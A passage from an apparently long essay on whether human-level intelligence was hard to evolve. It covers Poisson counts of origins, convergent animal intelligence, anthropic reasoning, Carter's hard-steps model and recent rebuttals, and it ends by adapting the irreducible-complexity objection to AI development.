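A count of origins can be turned into a probability with the Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at random times. Let *L* be the number of origins of a capability that a planet like Earth can expect over its whole history (λ in the earlier example). Divide that history into *n* short periods, each with a chance *L*/*n* of containing an origin. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *L*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−*L*</sup> as the periods get shorter. The chance of at least one origin is therefore

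1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>.

If *L* is 4, as the number of origins of flight suggests, the result is 0.98. Flying animals would then appear in 98 of every 100 replays of Earth's history.

However, *L* is an average over many replays and we have seen only one, so four observed origins do not mean *L* is exactly 4. The next table shows the range of values of *L* that fit each count, using a 95 per cent confidence interval.

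| Origins observed | Plausible values of *L* | Chance of at least one origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.025 to 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.22 to 0.999 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.66 to nearly 1 |
| 40 | 29 to 54 | Effectively 1 |

Flight evolved independently four times, so it is hard to call it a fluke, though the lower end of the range of probabilities is well short of certainty. A single origin, as with human-level intelligence, is compatible with almost any probability. Even that range assumes too much in the case of intelligence because, as Shulman and Bostrom argued, observers always find at least one origin, however unlikely it was.

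These figures depend heavily on the assumption that lineages are independent, and shared machinery breaks it. Suppose that flight, eyes or intelligence can evolve only after some earlier event, such as the origin of the eukaryotic cell, and that this event has probability *p*. The chance of at least one origin is then

*p*(1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>),

where *L* is now the number of origins to expect once the earlier event has happened. If *p* is 0.01 and *L* is 4, the chance falls from 0.98 to just under 0.01. Observing four origins, or forty, does nothing to raise *p*. Repetition shows that the later steps were easy for lineages that already had what they needed.

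Competition between lineages breaks independence in the opposite direction. If the first phototrophs kept others from evolving, the observed count is too low, and *L* would have been higher without that competition.

The model also assumes that biologists can detect every origin. If each one leaves a trace with probability *q*, they should expect to detect only *qL* origins. Suppose there are four origins on average and three quarters of them leave no trace. Biologists would then find exactly one origin in 58 per cent of the histories in which they could find any. Vermeij's explanation is therefore quite plausible if losses were that heavy, but nobody has a good estimate of *q* for events a billion years ago.

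Finally, the calculation assumes *L* is the same for every planet in question. If half of them have an *L* of 8 and the other half can never produce the capability, the average is still 4, but the chance of at least one origin on a randomly chosen planet is only about 0.5. Earth's record is evidence about planets that share its relevant conditions, but we can't tell from it how many do.

### Intelligence in other animals

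Several distant relatives of humans solve problems, use tools and learn from each other. Mussini reviews the main cases. The dates in the table are his, except the one for crows, which is Moravec's.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Less than 10 million years ago | Flexible problem solving, toolmaking, local traditions |
| Elephants | Late Cretaceous, at least 66 million years ago | Strong memory and sense of number; captive elephants use unfamiliar tools and may solve problems by insight |
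| Crows | About 300 million years ago | Make hooked tools from twigs and leaves; match apes on many physical and social tests |
| Octopuses | Nearly 600 million years ago | Solve puzzles, navigate by memory, carry shells or similar objects to assemble into a shelter later |

Chimpanzees are the most similar to humans but add the least to the count, because much of what the two species share probably came from their common ancestor and so evolved only once. Elephants are better evidence of independent evolution, because the earliest known members of their group had small brains for their size. Biologists measure this with the encephalisation quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. The quotient was about 0.2 in an elephant relative that lived about 35 million years ago, and it is roughly ten times that in living elephants. It also rose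 in dolphins, from about 0.5 in the ancestor they share with hippos to between 4 and 5, which is higher than in any primate except humans.

Crows and octopuses are the strongest cases, because their brains differ so much from ours. The mammalian neocortex, which handles much of a mammal's complex thinking, has layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain has clusters of cells. Barron, Halina and Klein think the two probably process information in an equivalent way (*Transitions in cognitive evolution*, 2023). Biologists who compared chick, gecko and mouse embryos in 2025 found that neurons in corresponding circuits form at different times and in different regions, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates plausibly had no brain, according to Mussini.

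But neurons are another case of shared machinery. Barron and colleagues report that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice, and that most of a nerve cell's molecular parts are older than nervous systems. Even if octopus and human brains evolved separately, they evolved from parts that already existed. The repeated evolution of intelligence is therefore evidence about what happens once animals have neurons.

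Comparing the organisation of brains is one way to avoid being misled by similar behaviour. Barron and colleagues propose five transitions in how nervous systems process information:

1. Jellyfish and hydras have a diffuse net in which local connections control each part of the body.
2. Flatworms have a central brain, and signals pass mostly in one direction from the senses to the muscles.
3. Insect brains have loops that feed results back into earlier stages, so information stays active long enough for a kind of working memory.
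4. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, have several such looping systems that work on the same information in parallel.
5. Humans can also represent and change the flow of control in their own brains, which Barron and colleagues call reflection.

If the common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods had no brain, the fourth kind of organisation evolved at least twice. The fifth is known only from humans. Barron and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that each transition first spread because it let brains do existing tasks more efficiently, and only later allowed new abilities to evolve. They say that transitions need not be inevitable.

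We also can't use how often major transitions occurred in cells or bodies to estimate how often they occur in brains. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, argues that transitions in life and transitions in cognition belong to different categories. On the stricter definition he prefers, a major transition in life joins smaller units into a new individual, as cells join to form a body. This definition excludes human language, which does not join people into a new individual.

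Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Monkeys that pound stones accidentally produce sharp flakes that are almost indistinguishable from what may be some of the earliest human cutting tools. An archaeologist who found only the flakes could easily credit the monkeys with a skill they do not have. Mussini sees the resemblance as evidence that early humans started from a simple and widespread behaviour, but it is equally a reason to be careful about inferring intelligence from what an animal makes.

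It is also unclear whether these abilities would scale up to human level. The best candidate is the New Caledonian crow. Its tool designs vary from place to place and seem to have improved step by step, which hints at cumulative culture, but the improvement does not appear to be open-ended as it is in humans. Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study by Roth and Dicke that found no higher cognitive ability in humans "without any precursors" in other species. This is a weak standard, because a species can have a precursor of language without having language.

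The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argued that if the octopus lineage has been intelligent for some 600 million years without developing technology, intelligence doesn't naturally lead to technology. Mussini replies that octopus intelligence is more recent than the lineage. The ancestors of octopuses had simple brains, and complex ones evolved after the group lost its outer shells and faced more predators. He finds the same pattern in mammals and birds. Nearly all the lineages that combine large brains, tool use and social learning acquired these traits within roughly the last 100 million years, and most did so in the last 34 million.

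Mussini attributes this to the growing diversity of life, which gave evolution more starting points. The Poisson calculation still works if the rate rises over time, because it depends only on the total. It would be a bigger problem if one change in the environment had made large brains worthwhile for many lineages at once, because their origins would then be partly a single event. Mussini considers this explanation but prefers his own, under which the origins are closer to independent.

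### Gould, Conway Morris and the limits of repetition

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could rewind the history of life and run it again. Blount (2017), in *Replaying Evolution*, says that either the living world we know would evolve again or a different one would. Gould expected a different one, and called the course of evolution "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable" in a passage quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 508 million years old that preserves many strange body plans. According to *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*, he reasoned that only a few of these body plans survived, and that modern animals would look very different if extinction had spared others.

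Conway Morris, who sees convergence at every major step in the history of life, expects a replay of evolution to produce much the same capabilities. He therefore has to explain why some capabilities evolved only once. Part of his answer is that the first organisms with an innovation keep others out of their niche, which is called incumbency. Nautilus mentions another possibility, that some species are unique because they live in unique environments.

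Much of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris comes from asking different questions. Gould's fossils are evidence about which lineages survive, while Conway Morris's examples are mostly of functions. If different Burgess Shale animals had survived, there might have been no vertebrates, but eyes and wings could still have evolved. Functions matter more than lineages for the argument about AI, so Conway Morris's question is more relevant. His evidence is strong for sight and flight, and fairly strong for problem solving. Vermeij goes further and expects even human language to evolve again if evolution were replayed, but language evolved only once, and recently, which is too little evidence for that much confidence.

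In 2020, the philosopher Russell Powell tried to identify which features of life are robust enough to expect elsewhere. According to Mussini, Powell thinks open-ended cumulative culture, the kind that led to human technology, is unlikely to arise again on other planets, "even those that evolve complex brains, sociality, and intelligence broadly conceived". This view fits the record of origins better than Gould's or Conway Morris's because it distinguishes capabilities that evolved repeatedly from those that did not.

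Mussini disagrees about the last step because he doubts that such a quick change could be the bottleneck. The human lineage separated from that of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago, and he puts the final stretch, from the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans to modern behaviour, at only tens to hundreds of thousands of years. The major transitions are hundreds of millions of years or more apart. But a change can be quick and still very rare, so whether this one was the bottleneck depends on how many lineages reached the same starting point and went no further.

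His own review suggests at least nine: baboons, macaques, spider monkeys, capuchins, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses. Some are closer than others to the human starting point, and octopuses in particular are much less social. None has developed open-ended cumulative culture. If each had had a one in ten chance of doing so by now, there would still have been a 39 per cent chance that none would. If each had had a one in a billion chance, almost certainly none would have. The record of other animals is therefore not enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

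## Correcting for the fact that we could only observe a success

We cannot learn from other animals whether the last step to human-level intelligence was merely uncommon or close to impossible. Nor can we conclude that the step was fairly easy because it happened on Earth, since nobody could have asked the question on a planet where it never happened. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

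In Shulman and Bostrom's easy case, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, while in their hard case only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain a few civilisations even in the hard case. Then every civilisation in either case will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Since this observation was certain either way, it isn't evidence for either case over the other.

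### What a single origin is worth

The Poisson calculation for counting origins needs a correction for this. With *L* expected origins of human-level intelligence, the chance of exactly one is *L*e<sup>−*L*</sup>. Planets with no origins have nobody on them to do the counting, so we have to divide by the chance of at least one:

*L*e<sup>−*L*</sup> / (1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>).

| *L* | Chance of exactly one origin, all planets | Chance of exactly one origin, planets with at least one |
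|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 10<sup>−1000</sup> | About 10<sup>−1000</sup> | Almost exactly 1 |

Without the correction, a single origin favours an *L* of 4 over an *L* of 0.01 by about seven to one. The correction reverses this, favouring 0.01 by about 13 to one. But once *L* is below 0.1, the corrected probability of a single origin is always above 0.95 and hardly changes. A single origin therefore fits any small *L* about equally well, and we cannot use it to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

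Even the 13 to one is too strong, because the first technological species on a planet may stop others from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, or among primates generally, and that humans then "pulled up the ladder". If the first such species always blocks the rest, every observer sees exactly one origin whatever *L* is, so the count is no evidence about *L*. Blocking would be less common if most intelligent species could not handle objects well enough to build technology. Shulman and Bostrom think this unlikely, since most clever animals, with the possible exception of whales and dolphins, can use tools.

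The first such species would usually find itself alone even if it did nothing to prevent others from evolving. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. At a rate of four origins in five billion years, the chance of another origin within 200,000 years is about one in 6,000. Even if all four expected origins fell within the last 100 million years, the chance would be below one in a hundred. A later species might find traces of an earlier one, although Mills and colleagues note that the remains of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago could be very hard to recognise.

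### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Dividing by the chance of at least one origin depends on a disputed rule about what observers can learn from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules in a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. The people know the set-up but cannot see or contact one another. You are one of them, and you must judge how the coin landed after finding that your room number is 10 or lower.

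Under the **Self-Sampling Assumption**, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your observer class, which here is everyone God created. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin lands heads, everyone has a number of 10 or lower, but if it lands tails, only one person in a hundred does. Seeing a number in that range therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

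Under the **Self-Indication Assumption**, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because you exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely. Seeing a low number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, which leaves heads and tails equally likely.

| Rule | Before seeing the room number | After seeing a number of 10 or lower |
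|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Even odds | Heads favoured 100 to 1 |
| With self-indication | Tails favoured 100 to 1 | Even odds |

The two rules differ just as sharply on intelligence. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the observer class, all observers live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so our existence doesn't favor either case. The easy case contains 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us, so under self-indication we should multiply its odds by that number. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

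Self-indication favours easier evolution only up to a point, because only observers who see what we see count. If intelligence usually appeared soon after life did, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet 4.5 billion years old. If civilisations were common and spread between stars, one of them might have settled Earth before humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under self-indication, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Self-indication also favours explanations for the absence of visible aliens in which civilisations are common but don't spread between stars, for instance because interstellar travel is practically impossible.

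The evidence of repeated evolution from octopuses and crows matters mainly to people who reject the self-indication assumption. People who accept it already have a strong reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, because the assumption favors hypotheses on which more observers exist.

### Why repeated origins escape the bias only partly

Under self-sampling, the useful evidence comes from features of Earth that observers did not need in order to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Humans do not descend from echolocating animals and could have evolved without them, so our existence did not guarantee that we would find any. Finding them makes the 100 per cent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1 per cent hypothesis.

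The intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence of the same kind. Humans could have evolved without clever octopuses, so if that level of intelligence were extremely hard to evolve, octopuses would probably not have it. Shulman and Bostrom treat difficulty as a list of obstacles, each with some probability of being severe. Convergence removes some of these obstacles, especially those between the first simple nervous systems and brains like a crow's, and so lowers the overall probability that intelligence was hard to evolve.

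Convergent evolution cannot rule out obstacles that came before the lineages split, and observation selection makes this worse. If an earlier event was necessary for humans to exist, we would find that it had happened even if its probability were one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. The luck could have been in the layout of the Solar System, the design of early neurons, or some obscure genetic mechanism that octopuses and humans inherited from their worm-like common ancestor. Shulman suggests that this ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend, in which case octopuses and crows would owe their intelligence to the same luck as we do.

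Convergence also cannot rule out obstacles that only our lineage has passed. Behaviour in other species that looks like an early version of human thought may come from a brain that evolution cannot develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but whose methods do not easily carry over to other tasks.

### Objections to the two assumptions

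The main problem with self-sampling is that it does not specify which observers to include. In the coin toss, if the class contains only people who have already found a low number, finding one does not change the odds. The choice of class matters much more for the question of intelligence. If the class included every animal with a mind, such as crows and octopuses, human-level minds would be an extremely small share of it in the hard case. Finding that one is human would then favour the easy case almost as strongly as self-indication does. Leaving crows out seems sensible because they cannot ask how hard they were to evolve, but self-sampling does not require it. Shulman avoids part of the problem by sampling planets with civilisations instead of individual observers, though self-sampling does not require that choice either.

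Self-sampling also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births like a room number. On this argument, an early place makes it more likely that few people will ever live, so humanity will probably end fairly soon. Many people find it hard to accept that this conclusion requires no evidence about wars, diseases or asteroids. Philosophers have repeatedly developed self-indication to avoid this conclusion.

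Shulman supports self-indication with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random telephone number if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you have good reason to think the coin landed tails. The comparison is imperfect because people who aren't called still exist and can learn from not being called, while people who never exist can't observe anything.

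Self-indication has even stranger consequences than the Doomsday Argument. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, self-indication makes you certain that you live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, imagine a theory that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies of itself on "other planes". Under self-indication, this theory would be hard to refute, because the extra observers would outweigh its implausibility. Shulman and Bostrom note that self-indication can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty.

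Philosophers have not settled the dispute. A case for AI that depends on self-indication will persuade only people who accept these consequences, so it matters how much evidence remains without it.

### Carter's argument from timing

We can learn something from dates even about steps on our own line of descent. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that human observers had taken roughly half of the Sun's expected ten-billion-year lifetime to appear. According to Mills and colleagues, he assumed that the evolution of life and the burning of the Sun "have nothing directly to do with each other". If so, we need some other explanation for why the two take similar lengths of time.

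Carter considered three answers to how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers. If it needs far less time than a star's lifetime allows, observers should appear early, and we did not. If it needs about the same time, the match is a coincidence between unrelated processes, which he thought implausible. If it needs far longer, most stars make life impossible before observers appear, and on the rare planets where observers do appear in time, they will probably appear late. Carter preferred the third answer and concluded that observers like us are very rare.

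Carter's dismissal of coincidence can be roughly checked. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) finds that only 1.3 per cent of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides have half-lives within a factor of ten of a year (between a tenth of a year and ten years). The average over three such examples is 2.6 per cent. Unrelated timescales seem to match rarely, but this supports Carter only if the timescales of evolution and the Sun are unrelated.

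Carter then divided the route to intelligence into steps. A hard step is a necessary one whose expected waiting time is longer than the time the planet stays habitable. Easy steps happen quickly enough to ignore.

### Hanson's locks

Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of how oddly hard steps behave. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by random trial. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful hour, the times might be about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out by their short times, but the other three look alike, although one is a hundred times harder than another. A lock that would take a million years on average would look the same, because it would also have had to open within the hour.

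A short calculation shows why. Suppose two hard steps happen at rates *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, both very slow. The chance that both would happen by time *t* is about *r*<sub>1</sub>*t* × *r*<sub>2</sub>*t*, and half the time they would come in the right order, which gives *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sup>2</sup>/2. With *n* steps the chance is

*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>…*r*<sub>*n*</sub> *t*<sup>*n*</sup> / *n*!

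so it grows as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Now consider only the planets that finish before habitability ends at time *T*. The share of them that had already finished by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Because the rates cancel, we can use dates to learn about the number of hard steps, but not about how hard any of them was. The same mathematics applies to human cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021).

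On planets that succeed, the times of the steps are spread like *n* random points between 0 and *T*. On average, they divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 equal parts, and the last part is the time left after intelligence appears. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through.

| Hard steps | Average arrival of intelligence, as a share of the habitable period | Successful planets that finish by the 80 per cent point |
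|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 12 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | About 2 in 10 billion |

The figure for seven steps agrees with Hanson's calculation that 21 per cent of successful planets would have developed intelligence as early as Earth did. The unrounded fraction, (4.5/5.6)<sup>7</sup>, is about 0.22.

Estimates of the number of hard steps have changed mainly with estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable. Feoli, in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?*, quotes Carter as saying he had expected the number to be "very large" before he calculated that it was at most two. That calculation assumed the biosphere could last for the Sun's full ten billion years. Climate models later cut the estimated time remaining to about one billion years, because the brightening Sun will overheat the planet long before it burns out. The Earth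 scientist Andrew Watson then made a best guess of four hard steps in a 2008 paper, and Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his own estimate to five or six.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that Earth will stay habitable for longer than previously estimated, which implies fewer hard steps. Mills and colleagues cite a range for the remaining time whose upper end is 1.9 billion years. If that much time remains, the share of planets with seven hard steps that complete them as early as Earth did falls further, from 21 to about 8 per cent.

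### What timing can and cannot rule out

The upper limit on the number of steps is only approximate. Shulman considers more than seven unlikely, but a result that occurs on a fifth of seven-step planets is not surprising, and even twelve steps are hard to exclude. Hundreds of steps are much easier to exclude, so it is very unlikely that human intelligence needed a long series of improbable events spread over the last few billion years.

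Two hard steps are also unlikely to have happened close together. If there were seven, and the last one produced humans, there is about a 0.8 per cent chance that any of the other six happened in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and about an 11 per cent chance that any happened in the roughly 85 million years since the earliest primates. This suggests that there was at most one hard step between apes and people.

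But that one step could have been arbitrarily improbable, because its difficulty cancels out of the calculation. Graham, Halevy and Abbot say of their own result that a single hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare, even though fewer hard steps might suggest that it is more common.

Some kinds of bad luck cannot be detected from the dates. Hanson and colleagues describe "try-once" steps, which either happen at a particular moment or never happen. For example, a planet might need the right mass from the start. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem with brains. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly all are of a kind that cannot develop into human-level minds, and whichever kind comes first keeps out the rest. Few planets could then produce human-level minds, and those few would have the same timetable as Earth.

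The model also assumes that a completed step stays completed, although an asteroid could wipe out the only species that has completed it. Planets that succeed would tend to be those that finished quickly between disasters, so the dates of the steps would lead us to underestimate the number of hard ones. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) examines this effect. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is small at plausible rates of disaster, because long quiet periods also give hard steps more time to happen.

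Life's early appearance on Earth is weaker evidence that life arises easily than it seems. In 2002, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued that the faster life arose on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere, as Lineweaver recalls in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. Hanson had already warned in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that selection weakens this inference. If Earth could support life from 4.2 billion years ago and life had begun by 3.8 billion years ago, it took about 8 per cent of a habitable period of 5.2 billion years. With four hard steps, the first would come that early on about 27 per cent of successful planets, even if the origin of life were extremely improbable.

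### The case that intelligent life is rare

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose the steps and estimated how long each one typically takes, whereas the usual calculation assumes that the steps are hard and estimates how many there were. Their full model has four steps: the origin of life, the eukaryotic cell, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They assumed that each step, once possible, has a constant chance of happening per year, and they corrected for the fact that observers only see complete sequences.

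Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a range of beliefs and revises them using the dates. They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each step takes. The average waiting time could be anything from a few minutes, the time a fast bacterium needs to divide, to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every factor of ten in between equally likely.

The table shows their final probability that a planet like Earth has at least a given chance of completing the steps in time.

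| Steps in the model | Chance of at least 1 in 100: before and after using the dates | Chance of at least 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42%, then 2.6% | 66%, then 25% |
| Life, eukaryotic cell, intelligence | 27%, then 0.2% | 51%, then 5.9% |
| All four | 18%, then 0.03% | 39%, then 1.4% |

The three-step model gives a 70 per cent probability that the chance of success per star is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>, or fewer than about one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

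These numbers depend heavily on the starting beliefs, which allow waiting times for a single step to span 24 orders of magnitude. The dates are strong evidence against waits much shorter than 100 million years, which removes about 13 of those orders of magnitude. Of the 11 that remain, more than nine cover waits longer than Earth's habitable lifetime, and the dates fit all of these waits about equally well. Most of the remaining probability goes to very slow steps because they made up so much of the original range. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the starting beliefs, not the data, determine how seriously to take extremely long waits.

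Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated what would change the result. With three steps, they would have to lower the longest average wait they allow from 10<sup>19</sup> years to about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligent life is above 10 per cent. They consider that limit unrealistically low, because a step might require a rare combination of many elements. But their own example of protein folding shows how badly such reasoning can overestimate difficulty. A protein that searched at random through its possible shapes would take far longer than the age of the universe to fold, yet most proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably. They reply that no such selection existed before life began. That is a good reason to allow for a very long wait for the first cell, but a weaker reason to allow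 for one before intelligence, which evolved in animals that natural selection had been shaping for hundreds of millions of years.

A second independent origin would change the estimates much more than a new date would. If a step happened twice, extremely long waiting times become almost impossible, but even fossils of complex cells from three billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years. Lost lineages of the kind Vermeij described therefore matter a great deal, because the model counts each step as a single event and one recognised repeat would overturn the estimate for that step. The model also treats everything from sexual reproduction to human language as one step, which leaves out evidence that much of what came between them evolves easily.

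Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a way to test their model. Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, can last about a trillion years, far longer than the Sun. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, hard steps would have much more time to happen there, and most observers should live around red dwarfs. Because we don't, the model predicts that those planets are less suitable for life than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000.

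Finally, the result depends on the assumption that our existence is not evidence about how common intelligent life is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that adopting the self-indication assumption instead would rule out extremely slow steps and favour rates that reliably lead to intelligent life.

### The case against hard steps

Mills and colleagues (2025) approach the question through the history of Earth's surface instead of statistics. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, animal multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but the first occurrence could have blocked later ones, or lineages from other occurrences could have died out. Mills and colleagues propose instead that humans arrived late because Earth was unfit for them until recently.

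Mills and colleagues' best evidence is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. Earth reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of its history so far. Fire in the open needs about 88 per cent. Complex cells and animals need much less, but they probably could not appear until the first lasting rise in oxygen, after about 52 per cent of Earth's history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason for a great delay, but Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest several.

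They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge that their five candidates are roughly evenly spaced, about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts. This spacing is weaker support for the model than it appears, because some authors choose candidates partly for their even spacing.

In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to account for oxygen. In one version of their model, vertebrates could not reach land until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land. This made fast steps more plausible, but over 60 per cent of the probability was still on rates at which intelligent life has less than a one in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of evolving. This is unsurprising, because their starting beliefs were as wide as before. A late change in the environment can explain why a step happened late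 without showing that the step was easy.

The oxygen account also doesn't fully answer Carter's question of why two unrelated processes take similar lengths of time. If slow geology replaces slow biology as the explanation, we still need to explain why Earth's geology and the Sun's evolution have similar timescales. The astrophysicist Mario Livio proposed that they are linked because complex life on land had to wait for a protective ozone layer, whose growth depends partly on the star. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may rise much faster on other planets. If so, most civilisations should appear earlier than ours did.

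Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, answered them six months later by accepting the delays and keeping the hard steps. He added periods during which the next step cannot happen, such as the time oxygen took to build up after photosynthesis evolved. If these delays total Δ, the last of *n* steps should come on average at

(*nT* + Δ) / (*n* + 1).

With *T* at 5.7 billion years and no delays, the best fit for humans is four hard steps. With delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates for the hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

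He includes the human step because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Lack of oxygen cannot explain most of that wait, since by Mills and colleagues' own dates there has been enough of it for about 400 million years. The growing diversity of life might explain it, as Mussini argues, or the step might have been improbable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also focuses on an early step and a recent one, with the genetic code and symbolic language as its bottlenecks. These are close to the two steps Carter first proposed, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

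Telescopes may settle part of the dispute in the coming decades. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen in their atmospheres. Watson expects we will almost certainly find none with an atmosphere shaped by photosynthesis like Earth's. Oxygen can also form without life, so he recommends looking for it together with methane, since the two react and would not last together unless something kept producing them. A clear detection would show that photosynthesis is not a hard step, but it would not show whether the step from clever animals to people is hard. Astronomers would have to find signs of alien technology to learn about that step.

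## The objection from irreducible complexity

General intelligence may be irreducibly complex, meaning that its parts were useless until all of them were present. If so, natural selection could not have favoured them one by one, and they could only have come together by luck. That would make the step from clever animals to people improbable.

The objection is just as serious for AI. Suppose that general intelligence requires ten components, and that a machine with nine of them is no more generally intelligent than a machine with none. A laboratory that had built nine couldn't tell that it was close, and its funders would have no reason to keep paying. Improving existing systems a little at a time would fail, as natural selection would, because the first nine components would bring no reward. Researchers would need extraordinary luck or a theory that identified all ten components in advance.

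No AI researcher seems to have published the objection in this form. It is a reconstruction from a dispute in biology.

### Behe and Muller

The biochemist Michael Behe introduced the term "irreducible complexity" in his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*. In a speech that year, which the University of Utah's *Irreducible Complexity* reproduces in part, he applied it to a system of interacting parts in which removing any one "causes the system to cease functioning". A mousetrap without its spring, for example, catches no mice at all. His biological examples include blood clotting, the immune system and the flagellum, the rotating filament that bacteria swim with.

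Behe argued that selection cannot assemble such a system directly, because every version with a missing part is useless. He allowed that a roundabout route might exist but thought it much less likely for systems with many parts. He supports intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this conclusion. *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation* (Bilokon, 2024) cites published proposals for how all three examples could have evolved. In *Reply to my critics*, Behe responds to experiments that supposedly show similar systems evolving.

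Even if Behe were right about evolution, his argument would not count against AI. He thinks irreducibly complex systems need a designer, and AI, like the mousetrap, has human designers. The objection to AI therefore needs a further premise, that engineers cannot foresee what general intelligence requires and so depend on small rewarded improvements, as natural selection does.

The geneticist Hermann Muller had described interlocking systems of this kind in 1918. In a passage reproduced by the TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist claims, he wrote that in evolution "a complicated machine was gradually built up" from many interdependent parts. A new part was at first merely helpful, but it became necessary once other parts changed in ways that relied on it. Muller used this to explain why so many mutations are lethal and, in 1939, why evolution rarely runs backwards. Behe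 overlooks the possibility that a part that is indispensable now was optional when it first appeared.

### How parts become indispensable

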